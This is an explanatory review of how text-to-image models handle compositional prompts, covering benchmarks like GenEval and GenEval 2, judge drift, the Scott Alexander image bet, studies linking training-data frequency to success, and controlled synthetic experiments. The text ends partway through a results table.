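These benchmarks split each prompt into claims that a program can check separately. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" contains five: there are pigs, there are three of them, they are pink, there is a sheep, and the pigs are jumping over it. After the image generator draws the prompt, an object detector with fixed rules or a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) checks each claim. The score is either the share of claims that hold or the share of pictures in which every claim holds, and the two can differ widely. If a generator gets each claim right 85% of the time and its mistakes are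 independent, all five hold in only 44% of its pictures.

### Three older benchmarks

The best-known benchmark is *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023). Its 553 prompts, such as "a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear", come from templates and cover single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts from two to four, positions, and pairs of objects with a colour each.

T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, is broader. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that the test set of T2I-CompBench++, the expanded version, has 2,394 prompts in eight groups, including shapes, textures and 3D spatial relations. A language model wrote some of the original benchmark's prompts, and not all of them work as tests. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites one about the flavours of an aged wine tantalising the palate, which no picture can clearly match or fail to match.

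DPG-Bench has 1,065 much longer prompts. *FiRe* (2026) explains that GPT-4 expanded them from shorter descriptions and that a vision-language model answers questions about the generated pictures.

By 2026 it was hard to tell good models from very good ones with these tests. Hu and colleagues note that top scores on GenEval rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. In the comparison in *Mage-Flow* (2026), GPT-Image-1, Nano Banana Pro, Seedream 3.0 and Qwen-Image all score between 85 and 89 out of 100 on DPG-Bench.

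### How GenEval drifted away from human judgement

GenEval checks images with an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. CLIP then classifies each object's colour, and a formula calculates relative positions from the objects' bounding boxes. When the benchmark came out, this procedure matched human judgments on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous.

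Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. They generated a picture for each of the 553 prompts with eight models, and a second set from longer, rewritten prompts with the six models trained for those. Three people judged every picture, for a total of over 23,000 judgements. The table shows the results for the original prompts, leaving out one model.

| Model | GenEval's score | Human score |
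|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The benchmark's detector stayed the same while the generated pictures changed, a mismatch Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. In one case, Bagel drew a toothbrush in the right place but the detector labelled it a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO appear in bathrooms and birds appear in the sky. The position formula is also unreliable for a suitcase under a table, because their bounding boxes overlap.

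The errors count against the better models, so GenEval understated progress. It also ranked the models wrongly, placing Gemini third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people placed it first, narrowly ahead of Qwen-Image. With rewritten prompts, people passed at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of the four newest models, which left the test little room to measure further improvement.

The problem persists because developers still report GenEval scores. *Mage-Flow* reports scores of 0.87 for Qwen-Image and 0.83 for Nano Banana Pro. Professional annotators in *Qwen-Image-Bench* gave them 3.04 and 8.65 out of 10 for matching the prompt. The two evaluations used different prompts, so the results don't strictly conflict, but GenEval scores are probably a poor basis for choosing between these models.

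### More elements in one prompt

GenEval 2, the replacement, has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten elements. An element is an object, an attribute, a number or a relation. The templates draw at random from 40 objects, 18 attributes, nine relations and the numbers two to seven, and produce prompts like "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo".

People checked every element in a sample of pictures from the same eight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of the elements right but only 31.0% of whole prompts. With rewritten prompts, the best model was Qwen-Image, at 85.3% and 35.8%. The table gives the share of pictures with every element correct, without rewriting. Each figure is based on about 50 pictures. The last column gives the share calculated for Gemini if each element independently had an 84.4% chance of being correct.

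| Elements | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Gemini, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 48% | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 8% | 28% | 46% | 58% | 51% |
| 5 | 2% | 16% | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| 6 | 0% | 26% | 34% | 36% | 36% |
| 7 | 0% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 18% |

Multiplying the chances of getting each element right explains Gemini's decline up to six elements. The model could be as good at combining things in a six-element prompt as in a three-element one and still fail more often, because it has more elements to get wrong. Beyond six, it does worse than this calculation predicts.

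Part of the reason could be that long prompts contain harder elements. A prompt has at most three objects, so a ten-element prompt must fill nearly every slot for numbers and relations. Gemini got 99% of objects and 91% of attributes right, but only 70% of numbers and 70% of positions. This doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because multiplying those rates gives 14% to 18% for a ten-element prompt with position relations, and the observed rate is 4%. Crowded prompts therefore probably make each element harder to get right, which would be a failure of composition and not just an accumulation of independent errors.

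For routine use, Kamath and colleagues replaced the human checkers with a method called Soft-TIFA. A vision-language model answers one question per element, and the method takes the probability p that it gives to the correct answer. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the score for the whole prompt:

$$\text{score} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

If a correct picture and an incorrect one are picked at random, the correct one scores higher 94.5% of the time. But the score isn't the percentage of pictures that are correct, because a failed picture can still score well above zero. For example, a picture with four elements scored at 0.95 and a fifth, plainly wrong, scored at 0.1 gets 0.61 overall. Human checkers judged 31.0% of Gemini's pictures correct, while its score was 44.6.

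*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) raised the score of FLUX.2 [klein] from 34.2 to 71.5 with a program that lists a prompt's requirements, checks each picture against them, and then edits the picture or starts again. The program made up to 32 pictures per prompt, and 13.6 on average. Generating 32 pictures and keeping the best reached only 41.6, so knowing which requirement had failed helped more than extra attempts. By October 2026, a system in *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) that also plans its own edits had reached 84.3.

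These scores measure a generator together with its checker, and they show that failures on crowded prompts are often repairable. In *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, Park and Han (2026) used generation and editing to assemble a set of images that satisfies all 800 prompts. The open models they tested still scored close to zero on the densest prompts when generating an image in one pass.

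### Which requests fail most

GenEval 2 covers only what its templates can express. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) instead started from users' complaints and sorted them into 27 failure modes, with 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each. Five open models generated images from the prompts, and a person marked each image as a success or a failure. The table shows three of the models' success rates on some of the modes.

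| Type of request | Flux | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours on the right objects | 93% | 97% | 40% |
| Textures on the right objects | 43% | 63% | 23% |
| Spatial relations | 50% | 23% | 10% |
| Leaving something out | 25% | 46% | 46% |
| The reverse of a normal relation | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Blended styles | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| Exact numbers of objects | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Long passages of text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
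| Average of all 27 | 51% | 40% | 21% |

All five models failed at numbers and long text, while every model except SDXL made few colour errors. Flux had the highest average score but was worse than SDXL at leaving out what the prompt excluded. Similarly, FLUX.2 [klein] was worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5 at avoiding forbidden properties.

The zeros for numbers seem to understate what the models can do. Kamath and colleagues' checkers found that FLUX.1-dev got 56% of the numbers in GenEval 2 right. FineGRAIN's prompts were written to provoke failures, and some of them need two numbers at once, as in "exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas". Each percentage is based on about 30 pictures, so a model with a true success rate of up to 10% could also score zero. The ranking of failure modes is therefore more useful than the percentages. All five models were already old by the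 end of 2025.

Hayes and colleagues also tested automatic judges. Their own judge has a vision-language model answer an open question such as "How many dogs are in this image?" and a language model compare the answer with the prompt. On prompts that some models passed and others failed, it agreed with the human verdict 67.4% of the time. VQAScore, a popular method that asks whether the picture shows the whole prompt, agreed 57.7% of the time, not much better than chance. For some failure modes, a vision-language model that had seen the prompt was more likely to say that the picture matched it.

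GenOlympiad deals with this by having its program draw a box around each object or a line along a compass needle, and ordinary code then does the counting or measuring. Hu and colleagues drop a task when this drawing step fails, so models aren't all scored on exactly the same tasks. Nano Banana Pro, the best image model on the benchmark, met every hard requirement in 23.9% of tasks.

### Altered rules and rare pairs

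Bertrand Russell described a chicken that expects food from the man who has always fed it, until the day he wrings its neck. Later retellings made it a turkey killed at Thanksgiving. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (June 2026), Lei, Pu and colleagues asked whether image generators similarly draw what usually happens because it usually happens.

Their benchmark has 1,092 scenarios from school physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, each in three versions. In a made-up example, the first prompt might ask for an ice cube in a glass of water. The second would say that ice is denser than water in this world and that the cube lies on the bottom. The third would give only the altered law, and the model would have to work out the result. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the scenarios, and five of the researchers selected them from 3,000 candidates.

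With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, Nano Banana Pro scored 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67 on the three versions, and Qwen-Image scored 0.80, 0.38 and 0.23. Part of the decline comes from the scoring rule. If a model scores below 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario, its scores on the other two become zero, which lowers weaker models' results more.

To find out why scores fall, Lei and colleagues ran two simpler tests on ten open models. One requires little drawing. Its 198 prompts use plain symbols and cover 33 rules, each in a normal form and several altered ones, such as gravity that pulls to the left. The models averaged 0.38 under the normal rules and 0.33 under the altered ones. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning about rules is the main bottleneck, but the models did almost as badly under the normal rules, so this test gives little evidence about whether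 habit gets in the way.

The other test removes the reasoning. It uses 113 rare pairs of concepts, and Gemini 3 Pro generated a common counterpart for each. The models averaged 0.97 on the common pairs and 0.85 on the rare ones, and every model scored 7 to 15 points lower on the rare pairs.

The gap is consistent, but 0.85 is a high score for pairs that are supposed to be outside a model's training data. The rare pairs came from LC-Mis, an earlier collection of combinations that image generators tend to get wrong. That choice probably widens the gap, since some of the pairs may be difficult for reasons other than rarity. "Rare" is also a judgement, because nobody counted how often the pairs appear in any model's training set.

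In a last experiment, similar to the trick of calling a wine glass a beer mug, Lei and colleagues replaced the name of the key object or attribute with a description in the prompts that state an altered outcome. All ten models improved, FLUX.2-dev from 0.42 to 0.51 and the others by 0.01 to 0.06. Names do seem to pull a model towards its defaults, though only a little.

### The same prompts, years apart

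Benchmark scores from different years are hard to compare when the judge drifts. Two people instead kept their prompts fixed and judged the images by eye.

Davis's *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* reports that ChatGPT failed on 11 of 17 prompts in November 2024 and on four of them in July 2025. When asked for a rabbit with four ears in 2024, it drew two ears three times in a row, making them larger each time. In 2025 it drew four right away. When asked for a violin without a bridge in 2024, it drew one with a bridge three times, even though it correctly wrote that the strings would lie flat against the body. In 2025 it drew the violin without a bridge.

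The four remaining failures were an aeroplane with eagle's wings instead of its own, a physically plausible coffee cup full of holes, a bicycle without wheels (the chain was wrong), and a bicycle with orange pedals (only one was visible). Davis then added a prompt for a bicycle with both pedals showing, and that also failed.

The other record is a $100 bet. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would handle composition by June 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. The five prompts included a stained glass image of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth, and an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. A model had ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least one picture was right in every detail for three of the five.

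| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen, same pictures | 1 | Staff of Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but readers objected. Surge's staff found that the llama had no clear bell on its tail and that the red basketball was closer to orange, so Alexander agreed to wait. Careful people can disagree about such pictures. For Imagen 3, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* counted four successes, while Alexander counted three.

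GPT-4o settled the bet on 1 June 2025 with five correct pictures, all on the first attempt. Gwern, whom both sides had named as final judge, agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander then combined most of the details in one prompt, which asked for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball and reading a newspaper, with the raven on its shoulder. GPT-4o couldn't get that quite right.

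In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but did not accept the conclusion. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in training data, perhaps with pictures made specially for them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five new characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed all four times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

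The contamination argument is reasonable but hard to test. Davis's prompts had also been public since 2022, and most still failed in November 2024, so publication alone wasn't enough for models to succeed on them. Marcus's prompt has far more elements than any of Alexander's. On GenEval 2, models that did well with three or four elements nearly always failed with nine or ten, and leaked prompts don't explain that drop.

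### A correct picture may show a familiar combination

Marcus's worry about specific prompts is part of a larger problem. These tests all measure whether a picture matches its prompt, but they can't show whether the combination was already in the model's training data.

Researchers who train models further and then test them on GenEval compare only the prompts when they check for overlap. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) used training prompts in GenEval's own format, none of them identical to a test prompt. That presumably still allows training on "a photo of a purple microwave and a green bus" before a test on "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave". *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes a stricter filter, which also removes near-identical wording from a pool of over 117,000 COCO captions. It found 186 captions close to a GenEval prompt and five close to a DPG-Bench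 prompt, so people had already photographed and captioned roughly what some GenEval prompts describe. Neither check covers the images the models were trained on before this extra training.

GenEval 2 is more likely to contain unseen combinations, because its templates combine words at random. Even so, the green bagel and the metal flamingo are less unusual than they sound, since American bakeries sell green bagels for St Patrick's Day and people put metal flamingos in gardens. Probably only the pairing is new, and a model that can put any object to the left of any other would have no trouble producing it.

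GenEval 2 has 40 objects and 18 attributes, which make 720 pairings. That is few enough for researchers to look up each one in a public collection such as LAION-400M, then compare scores on common pairings with scores on rare or missing ones. Kamath and colleagues don't report doing this. Nobody outside Google could do it for Gemini, because its training images aren't public.

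## Does the frequency of a combination in the training data predict success?

Stable Diffusion's training data, unlike Gemini's, is public. It comes from the LAION collections, whose captions researchers can search to test whether a model draws well whatever appears often in its training data.

The weaker version of this idea is that a model gets better at a concept as the number of training examples of that concept grows. The stronger version is that the combination itself has to be common, so separate images of astronauts and horses, however many there are, won't help a model draw a horse riding an astronaut.

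### Horses riding astronauts

In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) tested the stronger version of the claim on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They ran a parser over about 1.3 billion LAION captions and found a subject, verb and object in a tenth of them. They then chose 769 such triples that someone could draw, including reversed ones like "a ball chasing a dog", and generated one picture for each. Five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

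In one analysis of triples whose reverse never occurred in the captions, the rating rose by 0.31 for each tenfold increase in a triple's frequency, with the frequencies of the individual words held constant. That is a large effect on a scale of 0 to 1, but frequency predicted the ratings of individual pictures poorly. Its correlation with the rating was 0.42, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Eight of the 26 triples with more than 100 captions failed.

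Some triples that appeared in at most ten captions came out well. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a rare triple may benefit from a similar common one, so that many pictures of dogs biting bones could help with a hound chewing a stick, but they didn't test this. Some common triples also failed. In six examples of these, the subject always appeared and the object appeared in four, but only two showed the right relation. When rare triples failed, one of the two participants was usually missing.

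Among prompts that never occurred in the captions, the frequency of the reversed triple made no significant difference, although Lovering and Pavlick had expected a common triple to make its reverse harder to generate. The subject's usual role mattered more. Balls are usually chased, for example, so generators did poorly when a ball had to do the chasing. The frequency of the reverse did matter when both directions occurred in the captions and the prompt asked for the more common one.

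*Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes failures more to how common the reversed combination is than to how rare the requested one is. It reports that models fail at "mouse chasing cat" but manage "mouse chasing boy". If the only problem were that mice seldom chase anything, both prompts should fail, so the many pictures of cats chasing mice are a more likely cause. But cat and mouse may be an extreme case, because few pairs have such a fixed relation.

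The counts are rough. When Lovering and Pavlick checked 100 captions in which the program had found a triple, 36 didn't contain one. The study is also observational, and common scenes may be easier to draw for reasons other than their frequency. A woman walking a dog, for example, is a simple scene as well as a common one.

Training data are a better guide to a model's defaults, as DIMCIM's correlation of 0.85 suggests. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly found that mostly the same concepts appear together in generated and natural images, with some systematic differences.

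### How many pictures does one concept need?

Broader evidence supports the modest version. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five public training collections and compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of frequency. If a model scored 40 on concepts with 1,000 training images and 50 on those with 10,000, on this pattern it would need 100,000 images to score 60 and a million to score 70.

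The evidence for image generators is weaker than it looks. The main result uses an aesthetic score, which measures how attractive a picture is. Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends for how well pictures match their prompts, but only in an appendix. They also average the results over groups of concepts, which hides the kind of scatter that Lovering and Pavlick found.

In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) looked for the threshold number of images of a person, or of an artist's work, that a training set must contain before a model can produce a recognisable likeness. They estimate that measuring this directly, by training many copies of a model with different numbers of images of the same person, could cost $10 million, so they used existing models and compared different people.

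The researchers first found every caption that mentions a name. A program compared the image attached to each caption with up to ten reference pictures, because on average only 60% of the images show the person or style mentioned. The text-to-image model then made 1,000 pictures for the name, and another program scored their similarity to the closest training images. The researchers did this for 400 names in each of four groups and sorted the names by image count. An algorithm then found the first count at which the average similarity jumps. The table gives these thresholds in numbers of images.

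| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model (trained on LAION-400M) | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

The estimates are less exact than they appear. For celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1, repeating the calculation on random subsets of the names typically moved the result by about 85 images either way. The algorithm might also find a jump where the similarity actually rises gradually, as the straight-line pattern would suggest.

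Verma and colleagues assume that images of different people are similar enough for someone with 300 images to stand in for anyone else with 300. They also assume that the other people and styles in the training set don't affect the result, and that the model learns equally much from every image of a person. As a check, they trained an existing model further on people it had never trained on, and it needed about 250 images of each, roughly in line with the table. For 40 celebrities, the threshold agreed with the judgment of 15 people 82.5% of the time.

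The assumption about equal images is the weakest. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) give the example of Cacee Cobb in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, an earlier version of the study. She appears in 706 training images but is alone in only six, and the model drew her poorly. Politicians have about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may explain their lower thresholds. Resolution, variety and caption quality may also matter.

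Stable Diffusion also drew some people well despite apparently low image counts. It produced a fair likeness of the actor Thandiwe Newton, who had only 172 images under that name, but the researchers then found 12,177 more under the spelling "Thandie". All the other low-count successes turned out to have much higher true counts too. The same might explain some of the rare triples that Stable Diffusion drew well, since people could have captioned similar scenes in other words.

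A portrait of a celebrity is also close to what the training pictures already show. Even with a reliable threshold for faces, we wouldn't know how many pictures of glasses filled to the brim a model needs, or whether it can put a face it has learned into an unfamiliar scene.

### Two studies of CLIP disagree

Two 2025 studies of CLIP reached different conclusions about whether objects occurring together in the training data still matters when the model has enough examples of each object.

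In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP could find the photograph that belonged to a given caption in a standard test collection. CLIP succeeded if the right photograph was among its first ten choices. They separated out the captions whose objects all occurred in the training data but never all together. These made up 17% to 44% of the captions, depending on the training set.

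CLIP did nearly as well on these captions as on those with familiar combinations. Its success rate also rose steadily with the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

$$f_{\text{avg}} = (f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_n)^{1/n}$$

This average falls sharply when one object is rare, no matter how common the others are. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them, and that rare objects limit its performance.

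Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, concentrated on the pairing. Simply counting how often two words share a caption would mix up unusual pairs with rare words, so they used pointwise mutual information. It compares the actual probability p(a, b) that two words share a caption with the probability expected if they occurred independently:

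$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose that in a million captions "penguin" occurs 5,000 times and "broom" 2,000 times. By chance, the two words should share 5,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 captions. If they share only one, the ratio of actual to expected captions is 0.1, and the pointwise mutual information is ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3. A pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts scores 0, and a pair that occurs together more often, like "broom" and "dustpan", scores above 0. The geometric mean of the counts for "penguin" and "broom" is about 3,162, however many captions the words share.

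Qu and Xie chose 200,000 word pairs in which one word named a class from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and FLUX.1-dev generated a picture from it. They then used CLIP to identify the ImageNet object in each picture. CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest pointwise mutual information than on the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between accuracy and pointwise mutual information was 0.97, which must describe averages over groups of pictures, since CLIP's answer for any one picture is either right or wrong.

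FLUX.1-dev may have drawn objects less clearly in unusual combinations, which would exaggerate the effect. The researchers therefore also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points, though the correlation fell to 0.75. A larger CLIP model reduced the gap on the generated pictures only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

### Why the answers differ

A combination can be missing from the training data without being unlikely. If two words each appear in 100 out of a million captions, we would expect them to share only 0.01 captions by chance, so it means little that they share none. Many of the new combinations in the retrieval test were probably of this kind, and all of them came from real photographs. Qu and Xie, by contrast, deliberately included pairs that occur together much less often than expected by chance. One of their pictures shows a marksman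 with a blueberry muffin on his rifle.

Some of the new combinations may not have been new. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object only if it was in both the picture and its caption, so a photograph of a kitchen with a clock didn't count as a pairing of the two if the caption left out the clock. And if a caption named three objects, any two of them could have occurred together in training.

The tasks differ too. A retrieval caption names all the objects, so CLIP can match each one, and the answer counts as correct if it is among the top ten. In Qu and Xie's test only one of 1,000 labels is right, and the second object can mislead CLIP or help it. A dustpan, for example, makes "broom" a good guess even when the broom is hard to see. So the 14-point gap probably reflects both some help from familiar surroundings and harm from strange ones.

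The two results are compatible. CLIP can handle pairs it never trained on, though it does somewhat worse on odd pairs. Neither study tested both predictors together, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

### Recognising a pair and drawing it

These findings may not carry over to image generators. Qu and Xie found that FLUX.1-dev drew realistic pictures even of the unlikely pairs, which CLIP had the most trouble recognising. However, the two models had different training data, and FLUX.1-dev's isn't public.

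Generating an image can also be harder than recognizing one. CLIP can pick out a photograph of a dog and a piano by detecting each of them, wherever they are. An image generator has to determine how large the dog is and whether it sits on the piano or in front of it. Wiedemer and colleagues left diffusion models for future work, and they expect results to be less predictable for scenes with several objects that each have their own attributes.

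The bias in recognition could also distort tests of generation. Qu and Xie tested LLaVA, a language model that takes in pictures through CLIP, on questions whose correct answer was "yes", and it gave that answer more often when the things in the question commonly occur together. An automatic judge with the same bias would reject some correct pictures of unusual pairs and count them as the image generator's errors.

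### Balance against quantity

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) describes one of the few direct tests on image generation. The researchers trained diffusion models from scratch on 31 million captioned pictures, in four sizes from 100 million to a billion parameters. They then tested the models on pairs of concepts that generators tend to get wrong. Increasing the size beyond 200 million parameters brought much smaller gains.

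They then took two pairs of concepts that never occurred together in their data, a piano with a submarine and a volcano with twins. They started from a model that had not trained on these concepts and trained it further on separate pictures of each one, varying how many pictures they used. They tested each pair with 25 captions, using a vision-language model to check whether each result showed both things and related them correctly.

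| Pair | Pictures of the commoner concept | Pictures of the rarer concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Training on five times as much data made no clear difference. Removing 99% of the images of the more common concept raised the success rate for the piano and submarine from 20% to 56%. This is hard to reconcile with a simple frequency law. Balancing the data reduced the geometric mean of the two concepts' image counts from 1,500 to 150, so the rule that worked for CLIP predicts a lower success rate.

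The training setup may explain part of this. Every run lasted 20,000 steps, so the rarer concept made up about 1% of the training examples at a ratio of 100 to 1 but half of them in the balanced set. That would still mean that a concept's share of training can matter more than its number of images, and none of the LAION counts take that share into account. However, two pairs with 25 captions each are a small basis for a general rule.

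*Imbalance in Balance* also proposes a remedy that doesn't require discarding pictures. During training, the method gives more weight to the parts of a picture that the model predicts badly without a caption. These parts tend to show rare concepts, because predictions made without a caption lean towards common ones. The researchers report better results on three benchmarks.

*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) criticises earlier explanations based on frequency for not controlling the training data. Its own experiments have an advantage over the studies of Stable Diffusion because the researchers changed the data themselves. The more combinations they withheld from training, the worse diffusion models became at unseen ones.

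## Which unseen combinations succeed when the training data are fully known?

Researchers who make the training set know which combinations it contains. They write a program that draws simple scenes, choose which combinations to leave out, and train a small diffusion model from scratch on the rest. Then they ask the model for the missing combinations. If it draws a blue star after training on images that include no blue stars, it must have combined a color and a shape that it learned separately.

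The model usually receives labels or numbers instead of a sentence, so a weak text encoder can't explain its failures. A program can also score an image of a red triangle on a plain background much more reliably than a street scene.

### Why an ability can appear suddenly

Much of this work builds on *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), which used drawings of a single object that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The 5,000 training pictures covered four of the eight possible combinations: a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one respect. Three of the missing combinations, such as a small blue circle, differ from the nearest training combination in one respect, and the fourth, a small blue triangle, differs in two.

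The model learned the combinations in order of this distance. It got rough shapes and sizes right by its fourth pass through the training set, but drew nearly everything in red, the majority colour, until about the tenth. It learned to draw blue objects one step from the training set around the twentieth pass, and it learned the small blue triangle quite abruptly around the fortieth.

Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by multiplication. A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if its shape, colour and size are all right. If the model gets each right half of the time, independently, it gets the whole picture right 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. At 70% each the figure is 34%, and at 90% it is 73%. Steady improvement in the separate attributes therefore looks like a late jump in accuracy on the whole picture. In this experiment colour improved last, which delayed that jump.

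They also give a simple formula. Suppose that at every step of training the model has a chance p of learning each of n skills, and that it never forgets one. After t steps, the chance that it has all of them is

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With p = 0.1, the formula gives more than 90% after 22 steps for one skill, 32 for three and 44 for ten. Each added skill takes more steps, but fewer than the one before it. The formula assumes that the skills are independent and equally hard, but the slow progress on colour shows that they weren't equally hard even here.

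The choice of missing combinations mattered as much as their number. In a second training set, Okawa and colleagues again used four of the eight combinations: a large red circle, a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small blue triangle. Both values of every concept still occurred, but the only small objects were triangles. When asked for a small circle of either colour, the model drew a small triangle. Further training didn't fix this. Adding large blue triangles left the small circles wrong, and adding small circles made the model forget things it had already learned.

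Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of examples. About ten pictures of a large blue circle were enough for the model to start changing colours, while the ability to change shapes appeared only above a higher threshold. They suggest that developers who filter harmful material out of training data may not need to remove every picture, since a few leftovers could stay below the threshold. But the threshold differed even between these two simple concepts, so the results don't establish how many pictures of a real concept would be safe to leave in.

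The order of learning was partly the same on photographs of celebrities labelled by gender, smile and hair colour. The model generated one missing combination correctly before it did so for the training combinations, which Okawa and colleagues attributed to the larger number of women in the collection. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024), a later theoretical paper, reproduces the order with simple equations and predicts that the error on missing combinations can fall, rise and fall again early in training, a pattern the researchers then found in text-conditioned diffusion models. According to *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability Before Behavior in Diffusion Models*, a model may also have an ability long before ordinary prompts bring it out.

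### Six skills with exact ranges

The most detailed experiment of this kind is the Visual Generative Lab, by a group at Princeton University. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) drew 64 × 64 pixel images to study six skills separately. Four of the skills are quantities with a range, so a request can fall outside that range.

| Skill | Training values | Values tested outside the range | A picture passes if |
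|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | It overlaps the ideal circle by at least 90% |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre, across and up or down | At least 4 pixels outside that square | It is within 2 pixels |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 0° to 44° and 316° to 359° | It is within 5° |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | The number is exact |
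| Shape | Circle, square, triangle, diamond | None | The requested shape fits best |
| Colour | Eight colours | None | The requested colour is nearest |

A program judges the pictures using rules, not an AI model. For size, it separates the object from the background, counts its pixels to get the area A, and calculates the radius as √(A/π). It then divides the area the object shares with the ideal circle by the total area the two cover. If the requested radius is 20 pixels, a drawn radius between about 19 and 21 passes. Similar rules find an object's centre, compare an arrow with templates at every angle, or count separate blobs. Sethi and colleagues checked the rules on correct drawings from their own program, and on the main tests every drawing passed.

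For each quantity they trained a diffusion transformer with about 22 million parameters on 10,000 images. They repeated the training with different random seeds, which fix chance details such as the network's starting parameters, for a total of ten runs for rotation and three for the other skills. The table gives the average share of correct pictures, with the standard deviation between runs for values outside the range. The last column gives the score on those values for a program that always draws the nearest training value.

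| Skill | Training values | Values in between | Outside the range | Nearest value, outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% (± 7.5) | 7.1% |
| Position | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% (± 16.8) | 0% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 68.0% (± 28.9) | 11.2% |
| Count | 100% | not applicable | 52.5% (± 34.5) | 0% |

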